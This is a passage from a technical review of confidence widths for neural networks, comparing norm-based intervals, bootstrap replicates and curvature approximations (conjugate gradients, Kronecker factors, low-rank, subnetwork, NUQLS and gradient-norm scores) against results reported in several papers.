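The true functions in the experiments were smooth random functions built from a Matérn kernel, a standard choice that gives nearby inputs similar values. Inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution in 1, 10 or 100 dimensions, and the label noise had standard deviation 0.1. Before training, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori removed every example whose coordinates all lay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, to see whether the intervals widened where data were missing.

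The one-dimensional experiment used a ReLU network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units and a weight decay of $10^{-8}$. The intervals were wide in the region where data had been removed and beyond the outermost data, and narrow where there were many examples. They were narrower overall in larger samples. Where data were plentiful, they contained the true function even though they made no allowance for bias. The widths are the paper's clearest evidence that the norm can warn of missing data. The small weight decay probably helped, because even directions that the data barely cover then have eigenvalues well above $\lambda$.

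The higher-dimensional tests use a single hidden layer of 1,024 units and report averages over five trials. The target was 99% coverage, where coverage is the share of test inputs at which the interval contains the true value. These are the preprint's figures, with interval lengths measured from end to end (twice the confidence width):

| Dimension | Training examples | Coverage, norm | Coverage, bootstrap | Median length, norm | Median length, bootstrap |
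|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99.6% | 62.3% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 100 | 84.4% | 31.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 59.2% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 94.4% | 60.8% | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The norm-based intervals come much closer to the target than the bootstrap intervals do, but they miss it in seven of the eight settings. The miss is worse than it looks because Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori divided $\delta=0.01$ by the number of test inputs, so the intervals were meant to contain the true values at all test inputs simultaneously in 99% of trials. If there were no bias and the theorem's conditions were met, coverage should have been 100% in nearly every trial.

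Bias is the most likely reason for the shortfall. In ten dimensions, the mean squared test error fell only from 0.031 to 0.023 as the training set grew from 100 to 20,000 examples, and label noise can account for at most 0.01 of the error. More data should have reduced point variance far more than that. The weight decay was $10^{-3}$ for every sample size, and a fixed $\lambda$ leaves a bias that more data do not remove. Coverage accordingly does not approach 99% steadily. The median interval length also rises between 1,000 and 10,000 examples in both dimensions.

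Training may also have contributed. The theorem assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of $L_\lambda$. The optimiser was AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient steps, so it need not settle at such a minimum.

The removed region hardly matters in these tests. A standard Gaussian coordinate lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ with probability 0.38. All ten coordinates do with probability $0.38^{10}$, or about 7 in 100,000, so the removal would take out one or two of 20,000 examples. In 100 dimensions it would essentially never remove any, so only the one-dimensional experiment tests a hole in the data.

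The lengths in the table also come from different inputs than the coverage. For each test input, the preprint takes the interval length at the nearest training input and discards outliers, to measure length only where there are enough observations. In 100 dimensions, however, even the nearest training input is far away, so the interval at the test input itself could be much longer than the tabulated length.

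Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori chose $\lambda$ using the Winkler interval score, which is the interval's length plus a penalty if it misses the label. At the 99% level, the penalty is 200 times the distance from the label to the interval. With 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, the norm scored 2.9 and the bootstrap 10.5, where lower is better. But their version of the score compares the interval with the noisy label, not the true value. Someone who knew the true function and reported zero-length intervals would score about 16, worse than either method. The score therefore favors intervals long enough to contain noisy labels, even when shorter ones would contain the true function.

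They also varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. For the norm-based intervals, $\lambda$ controlled the trade-off between length and coverage. The bootstrap intervals hardly changed, possibly because the weight decay had little effect on how smooth the retrained networks were.

### What ten bootstrap replicates can show

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by imitating fresh data sets. It draws $n$ examples from the training set with replacement, retrains the network on them, and records the new prediction at $x$. After many repetitions, the middle 99% of the predictions serves as a 99% interval. The bootstrap needs no formula for the variance, and statisticians have proved that it works in large samples under regularity conditions. Like the sandwich norm, it does not detect a bias that all the retrained networks share.

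Each repetition is a complete training run, so Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori used only ten. Ten predictions are too few to determine the outer half per cent of a distribution, so the interval runs roughly from the smallest to the largest of them. In the ideal case, with no bias and symmetric errors, the true value is as likely as an eleventh draw to fall in any given position among the ten. It then falls inside their range with probability $9/11$, about 82%. Reaching 99% this way takes 199 repetitions.

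With ten replicates, the bootstrap can be expected to cover only about 82% of the test inputs. It covered 82.8% and 83.0% in ten dimensions with 10,000 and 20,000 examples, so falling short of 99% in those two cases is not evidence against it. Coverage was far below 82% with 1,000 examples (56.6%) and in 100 dimensions (42.2%), so something besides the number of replicates lowered it there. Bias would have this effect, and so would retrained networks that are too similar to one another.

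One could correct the bootstrap intervals without more training runs by treating the ten predictions as roughly Gaussian and multiplying their estimated standard deviation by the appropriate value from Student's $t$-distribution. At the 99% level, this would make the intervals about twice as long. The norm-based intervals in the table are 1.7 to 7 times as long as the bootstrap's, partly because their multiplier was so large. With 100 test inputs, for example, it would be 7.0 standard errors.

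The comparison mixes two questions: whether a method identifies the uncertain inputs, and whether its intervals are long enough overall. Scaling both sets of intervals to the same typical length before comparing coverage would separate them. The experiment shows that intervals from one trained network and the norm can have better coverage than the range of ten retrained networks. Supporting the abstract's broader claim of a better trade-off between coverage and width than a "gold-standard method" would require a comparison with a bootstrap that has enough replicates to meet its own target.

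### Searching over all parameters that fit

An older way to find an interval is to collect into a set $\hat\Theta$ every parameter vector that fits the training data almost as well as the best one. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest prediction at $x$ over $\hat\Theta$. This method does not use derivatives at a single fitted point.

If the set $\hat\Theta$ contains the true parameters with probability 95%, the interval contains the true value with at least that probability. The statistics software JMP does something similar for individual parameters of a non-linear model. It raises one parameter, refitting the others each time, until the sum of squared errors exceeds its minimum by a margin taken from the $F$-distribution.

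The weighted norm is the small-step version of this search. Suppose that $\hat\Theta$ allows the sum of squared errors to rise by $r^2\sigma^2$. If we linearise the network and ignore damping, a step $u$ away from the best fit raises the sum by $n\,u^\top Gu$ and changes the prediction by $g(x)^\top u$. The largest change within the limit is

$$\max_{n\,u^\top Gu\,\le\,r^2\sigma^2} g(x)^\top u=\frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\|g(x)\|_{G^{-1}} ,$$

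which for $r=1.96$ is the delta-method width.

The two methods differ when the curve bends within the set, as in the earlier example of an exponential curve with four observations at $x=1$, noise $\sigma=1$ and the estimate $\hat\theta=0.5$. At $x=2$ the delta method gives an interval from $-0.51$ to 5.95, and the search gives 0.45 to 6.91. The search follows the actual curve, and in this example its coverage is exactly 95%. Rescaling the weights does not change the search's interval either, because $\hat\Theta$ depends on the parameters only through what the network computes.

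It is hard to choose how large $\hat\Theta$ must be when a model has many parameters. In a linear model with $p$ parameters, for the set to contain the whole true vector with probability 95%, $r$ must be about 2.4 for $p=2$ and about 101 for $p=10{,}000$. With $p=10{,}000$, the resulting interval is about fifty times as long as one built to cover a single prediction. For non-linear models, theorists have set the size using covering numbers, which count how many distinguishable functions the model can represent. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori note that these counts ignore the data and that the resulting intervals are vacuous for overparameterised models.

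In a network with more parameters than examples, the search is also unbounded along directions that the data don't determine, so the interval can be arbitrarily long. Limiting the size of the parameters makes the interval finite, but its length then depends on that limit, much as the inverse-curvature norm outside the span depends on the damping.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because each test input needs its own two optimisations. For a network, neither is guaranteed to find the true extreme. Computation can be a problem even in kernel regression, where the optimisation is convex. In *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, Flynn and Reeb (2025) obtain confidence bounds by solving a conic program, a type of convex optimisation problem, and report that the direct version quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

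In 2012, El-Yaniv and Wiener used constrained fits for the more modest purpose of deciding when a least-squares model should decline to predict. They compare the model with the best one in its class instead of with the truth, so they ignore bias that the whole class shares. Under certain conditions, the fraction of inputs on which the model declines to predict goes to zero as the training set grows. For linear regression, they compute the decision exactly and efficiently, because each constrained fit is itself a least-squares problem.

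## Computing the norm for millions of parameters

An exact weighted norm for a network with $p$ parameters involves the inverse of a $p\times p$ matrix. Storing the matrix takes on the order of $p^2$ memory, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A network with ten million parameters is small by current standards, but its matrix has $10^{14}$ entries and fills 400 terabytes in 32-bit numbers.

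The kernel formula given earlier needs only an $n\times n$ matrix, which helps if the training set is small. With 50,000 examples, that matrix takes 10 gigabytes. With ten output classes, it has ten times as many rows and columns and takes a terabyte.

### Conjugate gradients

The norm at a single input does not require the whole inverse. It is enough to find the vector $h$ that solves

$$(H+\lambda I)\,h=g(x).$$

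The squared inverse-curvature norm is then $g(x)^\top h$, and the squared sandwich norm is $\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(g(x_i)^\top h\bigr)^2$, which takes one more pass over the training data to compute.

The method of conjugate gradients finds $h$ using only products of the matrix with vectors. A Hessian-vector product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move along $v$:

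$$Hv=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\nabla L(\hat\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\hat\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, gives this product exactly without forming $H$. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori note that this takes compute proportional to that of a single gradient of the loss.

The algorithm takes in the gradient $g(x)$, the damping, a routine for the products and a tolerance. It starts with $h=0$ and sets both the residual $r$ and the search direction $d$ to $g(x)$. Each iteration then does the following:

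1. Compute $q=(H+\lambda I)d$, the only expensive step.
2. Set $\alpha=r^\top r/(d^\top q)$, add $\alpha d$ to $h$, and subtract $\alpha q$ from $r$.
3. Replace $d$ by the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction. The multiple is the squared length of the new residual divided by that of the old one.

The iterations stop when the norm of $r$ is small enough. The algorithm stores only the current vectors $h$, $r$, $d$ and $q$, which take 320 megabytes for ten million parameters in 64-bit numbers.

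Damping largely determines how many iterations this takes. If $B$ is the length of the longest training gradient and $\varepsilon$ the required precision, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori give the number as of order

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{B^2}{\lambda}}\;\ln\frac1\varepsilon .$$

For $B^2=10$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this is about 1,400 at $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and 14,000 at $\lambda=10^{-5}$. (The formula assumes that the largest eigenvalue is at most $B^2$, which is guaranteed for $G$ but not for $H$.) Convergence can be much faster when many eigenvalues coincide, because in exact arithmetic the method needs only as many iterations as there are distinct eigenvalues. In practice, rounding errors increase that number. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori ran 1,000 iterations and found that reliable convergence often required 64-bit precision.

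Stopping too soon always makes the inverse-curvature norm too small. If $A=H+\lambda I$ has only positive eigenvalues and $h_k$ is the vector after $k$ iterations, then

$$g(x)^\top h_k=g(x)^\top A^{-1}g(x)-\|A^{-1}g(x)-h_k\|_A^2 .$$

The estimate rises towards the true value. Directions with small eigenvalues tend to converge last, so the error is likely to be largest at the inputs where a wide interval matters most.

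The calculation must also be repeated for each test input, because $g(x)$ changes. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori say it takes only mildly more computation than a gradient of the loss, but they assume that evaluating the loss takes about $n$ operations, whatever the size of the network. A fully connected network needs about $p$ multiplications per example, so evaluating the loss takes about $np$, and each iteration takes at least as many. In their experiments, they trained each network for 10,000 passes over the data. If every solve used its full 1,000 iterations, a hundred test inputs would require 100,000 Hessian-vector products, about the same work as training the ten bootstrap networks.

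For many test inputs, it may take less computation to calculate the derivative of $\hat\theta$ with respect to each training label's noise once and store the results. Each test input then needs only $n$ inner products. But with 10,000 examples and ten million parameters, the stored vectors take up 400 gigabytes. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also consider computing these derivatives by differentiating through the training run, which is impossible for someone who has only the final parameters.

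### When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues

Conjugate gradients minimise the quadratic $\frac12h^\top Ah-g(x)^\top h$, which has a minimum only if all the eigenvalues of $A$ are positive. Some may be negative if training stops short of a local minimum. The denominator $d^\top q$ can then be negative, which sends the step towards a maximum, or close to zero, which makes the step very large. Even an exact solution of the linear system may then be useless as a measure of uncertainty.

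In the two-parameter network from earlier, with $\theta=(2,3)$ and a single training label of 5 at $x=1$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is $-0.933$. At $\lambda=0.93$, the squared inverse-curvature norm at $x=1$ is $-2.0$, and the negative sign is an obvious warning. The squared sandwich norm is 4.0, which looks normal because an average of squares can't be negative. Software that reports only the sandwich norm should therefore also check the sign of $d^\top q$.

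Raising $\lambda$ until every eigenvalue is positive fixes the solver but changes the norm. Raha and colleagues use $G$ instead, which avoids the problem for any positive $\lambda$.

### What a diagonal matrix loses

All the remaining methods replace the damped matrix or its inverse with something simpler. The height and arm-span example shows how differently they can behave. The table gives squared norms with $\lambda=0.01$:

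| Matrix | $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(3,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.05 | 18.2 | 9.42 |
| Diagonal | 1.98 | 1.98 | 17.8 |
| Leading direction, with $\lambda$ for the other | 1.05 | 200 | 9.42 |
| Leading direction alone | 1.05 | 0 | 9.42 |
| First parameter alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 8.91 |
| Identity divided by $\lambda$ | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |

A diagonal approximation keeps the $p$ diagonal entries and sets the rest to zero. In this example, that discards the correlation of 0.9, the only evidence that a tall person with short arms is unusual. The diagonal matrix therefore gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ the same norm. It also makes $(3,3)$ the most uncertain of the three inputs, whereas $(1,-1)$ is the most uncertain under the exact matrix.

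A diagonal matrix can also greatly overstate the uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 parameters all have the same effect on every prediction. Predictions then depend only on the sum of these parameters, which the data determine, and the exact squared norm at a typical training input is about 1. The diagonal approximation treats the parameters as 1,000 separate unknowns and gives about 1,000.

Even computing the diagonal exactly requires a gradient for each output, so for networks with many outputs, software often samples labels from the model instead. Soen and Sun compare two estimators that do this, averaging either the squared gradients of the log-likelihood or its negative second derivatives. The squared gradients take little compute and are never negative, but they are noisy. For a Gaussian output, a diagonal entry estimated from one sampled label at a given input has a standard deviation of 1.41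 times its true value, and reducing that to a tenth of the true value takes 200 labels. The second derivatives have no sampling noise for last-layer weights at a fixed input, but in earlier layers they take more compute and can be negative.

### Kronecker factors

A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps some of the correlations within each layer. At one input, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the activations $a$ that enter the layer and the derivatives $b$ of the prediction with respect to the layer's outputs before the non-linear function. The layer's exact block of $G$ is the average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(bb^\top)$ over the training inputs, where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The approximation averages $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ separately, then combines the averages with $\otimes$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs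 and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of $10^{12}$ entries with two matrices of a million entries each. Only these two matrices need to be inverted, because the inverse of their product under $\otimes$ is the product of their inverses.

The approximation loses information about which activations occur together with which derivatives. Suppose that half the training inputs have $a=b=(1,0)$ and the other half have $a=b=(0,1)$. A test input with $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$ combines two vectors that each occurred in training, but never together. With $\lambda=0.01$, the exact squared norm is 100 for this test input and 1.96 for a training input, while the Kronecker factors give 3.85 for both.

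The usual version also ignores correlations between layers. When a chain of $K$ weights, all equal to 1, multiplies a single input, the exact squared norm at a training input is about 1, but treating the layers separately gives about $K$. Like a diagonal matrix, this approximation can make the norm too large or too small.

### Low-rank approximations and active subspaces

A low-rank approximation keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of $G$ with the largest eigenvalues. Like conjugate gradients, the Lanczos algorithm finds them using only repeated matrix-vector products $Gv$.

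The distortion depends on what happens to the other directions. If they all get the eigenvalue zero plus damping, the norm comes out too large, because the approximation discards what the data revealed about them. If the calculation ignores them altogether, the norm comes out too small. In the table, the squared norm of $(1,-1)$ is 200 one way and 0 the other, although the same eigenvector went into both calculations. (Local ensembles, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, use Lanczos iteration to look at the flat directions instead.)

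Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, compute the leading eigenvectors, whose span they call an active subspace, and draw random parameter vectors that differ from the trained parameters only within that subspace. They add eigenvectors until the resulting 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out labels.

The number of directions needed depends on how Edeling and Coveney scale the training loss. The standard Bayesian posterior sums the loss over the $n$ examples. They also try averaging it, which removes the factor $n$ from the curvature. On a one-dimensional curve, with a network of 2,701 weights, the averaged loss required two directions. The summed loss required 31 with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000. In a test on concrete strength, with about a million weights, the averaged loss required three directions,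 while the summed loss reached only about 60% coverage with 50 directions, the maximum they allowed.

They conclude that averaging gives a more stable, lower-dimensional description of the uncertainty. However, it does so by widening the intervals, by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ in directions that the data determine well. For the concrete dataset, with 927 training examples, that factor is about 30. These intervals no longer narrow as data accumulate, although a confidence width for the true function should.

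The coverage test favours wide intervals because the random draws reflect only uncertainty about the weights, while the held-out labels also contain noise. With the summed loss and a linearised network, intervals of two standard errors either side covered about 75% of the labels when $n=100$ and 40% when $n=1{,}000$. Correct widths would give similar coverage, so these figures don't show that the method failed. Fifty well-determined directions give an average variance of $50\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If that formula is exactly right, such intervals contain about 75% of noisy labels at $n=100$ and 34% at $n=1{,}000$. Adding $\sigma^2$ to the variance would be a more natural correction than removing $n$.

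### Keeping a subset of the parameters

Subnetwork methods treat $k$ chosen parameters as uncertain and the rest as known exactly, so they need only a $k\times k$ block of the matrix. The most common example is the last-layer norm, where the chosen parameters are those of the network's last layer.

Raha and colleagues prove that every such method understates the predictive variance of the full linearised Laplace approximation, and that adding parameters to the set never makes the gap larger. Their theorem concerns an average over inputs from the training distribution, but the reason is simple and applies to each input. For a matrix $A$ with positive eigenvalues,

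$$g^\top A^{-1}g=\max_{v\ne0}\frac{(g^\top v)^2}{v^\top Av}.$$

Keeping only some parameters restricts the search to vectors $v$ that leave the others unchanged, so the maximum can't be larger than it would be with all parameters.

Subnet Diagonal, an earlier rule for choosing which parameters to keep, selects those with the smallest diagonal curvature because they are individually the most uncertain. Raha and colleagues propose the opposite rule, Gradient-Laplace, which keeps the parameters with the largest average squared derivatives because the predictions depend on them most. If $G$ is diagonal with entries $s_j$, parameter $j$ contributes $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$ to the average squared norm, and this contribution increases with $s_j$. Raha and colleagues prove that for a class of matrices with very regular correlations and equal prior variances, the probability that Gradient-Laplace picks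 the best possible set tends to one as the data grow, while under the same conditions Subnet Diagonal picks the worst set.

A second method, Greedy-Laplace, also uses the correlations. It starts with the $2k$ parameters that Gradient-Laplace would choose and repeatedly selects the one with the largest diagonal entry, updating the matrix after each choice. Computing and ranking the gradients takes time roughly proportional to the number of examples times $p$, building the block takes about $nk^2$ operations, and the greedy choices take about $k^3$ more.

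Both methods were tested on a network of 98,801 parameters that predicts a song's release year and on image classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters. They reproduced the full method's standard deviations more closely than Subnet Diagonal or a set chosen by layer. The greedy version had no clear advantage on the smallest image classifier but a visible one on the largest.

These results apply to inputs that resemble the training data, and the ranking can reverse for unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier network with weights $w$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, no training prediction depends on $v_2$, so Gradient-Laplace with $k=2$ keeps $w$ and $v_1$. At the test input $(1,1)$ with $\lambda=0.01$, it gives a squared norm of about 1, while the exact value is 101. Subnet Diagonal keeps $v_2$ and gives 101. Raha and colleagues let the user rank parameters on a separate reference set, which would fix this example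 only if the set already contains inputs of the unfamiliar kind.

### A comparison in one piece of software

*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that provides several of these approximations for JAX, a Python system for automatic differentiation. The library represents the curvature matrix by its products with vectors and builds the chosen approximation from those products. The version described in the paper does not yet include a general Kronecker-factored option.

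They illustrate it with a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave. The table shows the negative log-likelihood, which penalises inaccurate predictions and wrongly sized uncertainties, so lower is better. For the first column of results, they chose only the prior precision $1/\tau^2$, using the marginal likelihood. For the others, they tuned both the prior precision and the noise variance to minimise the negative log-likelihood.

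| Matrix | Marginal likelihood, linearised | Direct tuning, linearised | Direct tuning, not linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.85 | 0.51 | 3.44 |
| Last layer | 1.53 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Low-rank (Lanczos) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.87 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 | 2.58 | 2.50 |

The diagonal matrix is the best of the four in one column and by far the worst in the next, so the tuning matters as much as the matrix. Linearisation matters even more for the full and low-rank versions. Weber and colleagues meant the experiment to demonstrate the software, and one small regression problem can't establish a general ranking. But the experiment does show that a result for one approximation, such as the diagonal, may not hold when the same approximation is tuned differently.

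### Sampling instead of inverting

If we can draw parameter vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $C$, then the variance of $g(x)^\top(\theta_s-\hat\theta)$ over the draws estimates $g(x)^\top C\,g(x)$ at any input $x$, without inverting a matrix. Drawing the vectors takes a lot of computation, but the same draws can be used for every test input.

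*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) introduces NUQLS, a method that obtains such draws by training. NUQLS first linearises the trained network around $\hat\theta$. It then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every parameter and runs gradient descent on the linearised network until it fits the training data again. Repeating this with fresh noise gives $S$ linear networks, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

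This works because every gradient-descent step is a linear combination of the training inputs' parameter gradients. Training can therefore remove the part of the random perturbation that lies in their span but leaves the rest untouched. If the network has enough parameters to reproduce every label and the training gradients are linearly independent, the variance of the predictions is

$$\gamma^2\Bigl[k(x,x)-k_x^\top K^{-1}k_x\Bigr],$$

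where $k$ is the neural tangent kernel at the trained parameters. Apart from the factor $\gamma^2$, this is the squared length of the part of $g(x)$ outside the span. Computing the formula directly would be expensive and numerically unstable, because $K$ usually has eigenvalues of very different sizes.

NUQLS is almost the opposite of the sandwich norm when $H=G$. Its variance is zero for any gradient inside the span, where label noise causes the uncertainty, and positive outside it, where the sandwich norm is zero. Wilson and colleagues see the absence of a noise term as an advantage for networks that fit their training data perfectly. But if the labels are noisy, a network that reproduces them is wrong at the training inputs, where NUQLS still gives zero variance. The user must also choose $\gamma$, which scales all the widths equally and can be tuned without retraining.

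Estimating the standard deviation at an input from a finite number of draws adds sampling error, typically about 25% with ten draws and about 7% with a hundred.

NUQLS is fast because each linear network starts close to a solution. On a data set of protein measurements, it took 1.4 seconds and reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.21 (lower is better). The linearised Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors took 9.5 seconds and reached 0.46. A deep ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starts, took 1,015 seconds and reached 0.20. On another regression task, which simulates a robot arm, the ensemble was clearly better, at $-0.91$ against $-0.80$ for NUQLS.

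For classifying small pictures of clothing, NUQLS took 89 seconds and the ensemble took 1,587. A last-layer Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors took 26 seconds, but its accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error were the same as the original network's to three decimals. The theorem behind NUQLS does not cover these classifiers, because the usual classification loss has no minimum when the network can fit every label. Wilson and colleagues deal with this by stopping the training early.

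### The length of the gradient alone

The crudest approximation replaces the inverse matrix with a multiple of the identity. The norm is then proportional to $\|g(x)\|$, the ordinary length of the gradient, and depends on the training data only through the trained weights. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) proposes this for large language models, where computing the norm takes a single forward and backward pass. The approximation assumes that the parameters are equally uncertain in every direction, which is called isotropy in the paper.

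Their most practical argument is that developers rarely release a language model's training data. Anyone else must estimate the curvature from substitute text, and the estimate will understate the uncertainty on the subjects that text covers. They tested this on a small language model that sorts posts from 20 internet newsgroups. The plain gradient length ranked test posts almost identically to curvature from all the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Curvature from a single subject area, such as science or computing, gave correlations between 0.920 and 0.962, and made posts on that subject look too certain. Combining areas did not reliably help. Curvature from a representative sample of all four areas distorted the comparison between subjects less than the plain gradient length did, so the argument applies only when no such sample is available.

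They also argue that the approximation improves with size. Most eigenvalues of a large network's curvature matrix are close to zero, so damping dominates in most directions and the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$. But the gradients at familiar inputs lie mostly along the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, since those eigenvalues are large because the training gradients point that way.

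In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, the squared norm at $\lambda=0.01$ was 59.9 for a typical training input and 1,100 for an equally long gradient outside the span. The isotropic formula gives 1,100 for both. These values would be the same in a network with a billion parameters where only 110 directions depart from isotropy.

Grünefeld and colleagues checked the score against long random simulations of the exact posterior on small problems. In classification, the rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They also tried the inverse Hessian in the two-class problems, where it helped very little. In a non-linear regression, the correlation was 0.81 for the gradient length and 0.97 with the inverse Hessian. As they enlarged a classifier from 12 to about a million parameters, the agreement first fell and then recovered to 0.87. They extended the comparison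 to about $10^8$ parameters with a less compute-intensive reference method, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.96. However, that method treats the parameters as independent, so it can't detect errors that come from ignoring correlations between parameters.

For a language model, they take the gradient of the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer. They combine its squared length, which they call the epistemic estimate, with an aleatoric estimate, meant to capture ambiguity in the question itself. The latter is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a token's probability. They tested four models on two sets of questions: TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table reports the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, averaged over the models, so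 0.50 is chance:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average of $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement in meaning between sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The combined score performs best on TruthfulQA, but most of its performance comes from $p(1-p)$, which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient to $p(1-p)$ improved performance significantly on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA, where the gradient length alone is close to useless. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong facts, and that uncertainty about parameters matters more when there are several plausible answers.

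The flatness of the S-shaped curve near 0 and 1, described earlier, is another reason. In a two-class model, for the same logit gradient, the squared length of the probability's gradient is about 640 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. The gradient of a token's probability likewise vanishes as that probability approaches 1. A confident mistake therefore tends to get a low score, however little training data bears on it.

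The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives that sample extra answers, not counting the time to generate the original answer. But because the multiple of the identity is unknown, the method can rank one model's answers but can't give any of them a confidence width. The scores also don't transfer between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from three models' scores, it did no better than chance on the fourth, and sometimes worse.

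## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

A confidence width is most useful for inputs least like the training data. Researchers have therefore tested curvature scores on white wines after training on red ones, on evening runway images after training on morning ones, and on photographs of objects outside a classifier's classes. The scores are usually higher for these inputs than for familiar ones, but few of the experiments test whether widths based on these scores would be accurate.

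### Ranking, error size and coverage

In a ranking test, the experimenter mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher scores. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 leaves it unchanged.

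An error test compares the score with the size of the network's mistakes, for example by correlating the two across test inputs. A coverage test needs an interval at each input and counts how often it contains the true value.

A method can pass the ranking test and fail the coverage test. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar inputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones, while the reported standard errors are 0.1 and 0.2. Every unfamiliar input gets the higher score, so the AUROC is 1, but the 95% intervals contain the true value at only about 16% of the unfamiliar inputs. Conversely, a constant interval of ±3.92 contains the true value at least 95% of the time in both groups, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every input gets the same score.

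Ranking tests and error tests can also give conflicting results. For the straight line fitted earlier to inputs at $-1$ and $1$, the norm is smallest at the midpoint, where there are no data. If the true function is a straight line, the prediction there is accurate and the small norm is correct. The small norm would still fail a ranking test in which the midpoint is labeled unfamiliar.

Even a perfect score can have a low correlation with the errors, because the size of any single error is partly random. If half the inputs have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 and the other half have standard deviation 2, a score that equals the standard deviation exactly has a correlation of 0.39 with the absolute error.

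### Keeping only the flat directions

Many parameter vectors may fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for a test input. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls such a prediction underdetermined and treats it as one form of extrapolation. Training twenty networks from different random starts would reveal the differences, but it would take twenty times the computation. The paper's method, local ensembles, estimates them from slightly altered copies of a single trained network.

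The copies must fit the training data almost as well as the original, so the alterations have to follow directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. Order the eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_p$ of $H$ by the magnitude of their eigenvalues, largest first, and treat every eigenvector after the $m$-th as flat. The score is the length of the part of the parameter gradient that lies in the flat directions:

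$$\mathcal E_m(x)=\Bigl(\sum_{j>m}\bigl(u_j^\top g(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

$\mathcal E_m(x)$ measures how sensitive the prediction at $x$ is to parameter changes in the flat directions. If we add independent random changes of variance $\epsilon$ to all the parameters and keep only their component along those directions, the prediction has standard deviation $\sqrt\epsilon\,\mathcal E_m(x)$ to first order.

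The flat eigenvectors are numerous and hard to estimate, so Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm to find the $m$ steepest eigenvectors and subtract the projection of $g(x)$ onto them. They compute these eigenvectors once and reuse them for every test input. The main constraint is memory, because the stored eigenvectors take up $m$ times as much space as the network's weights. The score includes directions that the data determine well if $m$ is too small, and misses some that the data don't determine if $m$ is too large.

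The squared inverse-curvature norm would divide each term of the sum by its eigenvalue. Madras and colleagues drop the division because an underdetermined network has eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them makes the estimate break down. People usually modify the matrix before inverting it to avoid this problem, but Madras and colleagues see the near-zero eigenvalues themselves as a sign of extrapolation.

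This objection has less force against the damped norm. If $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, then $\lambda$ times the squared norm is

$$\lambda\,g(x)^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{\lambda}{s_j+\lambda}\bigl(u_j^\top g(x)\bigr)^2,$$

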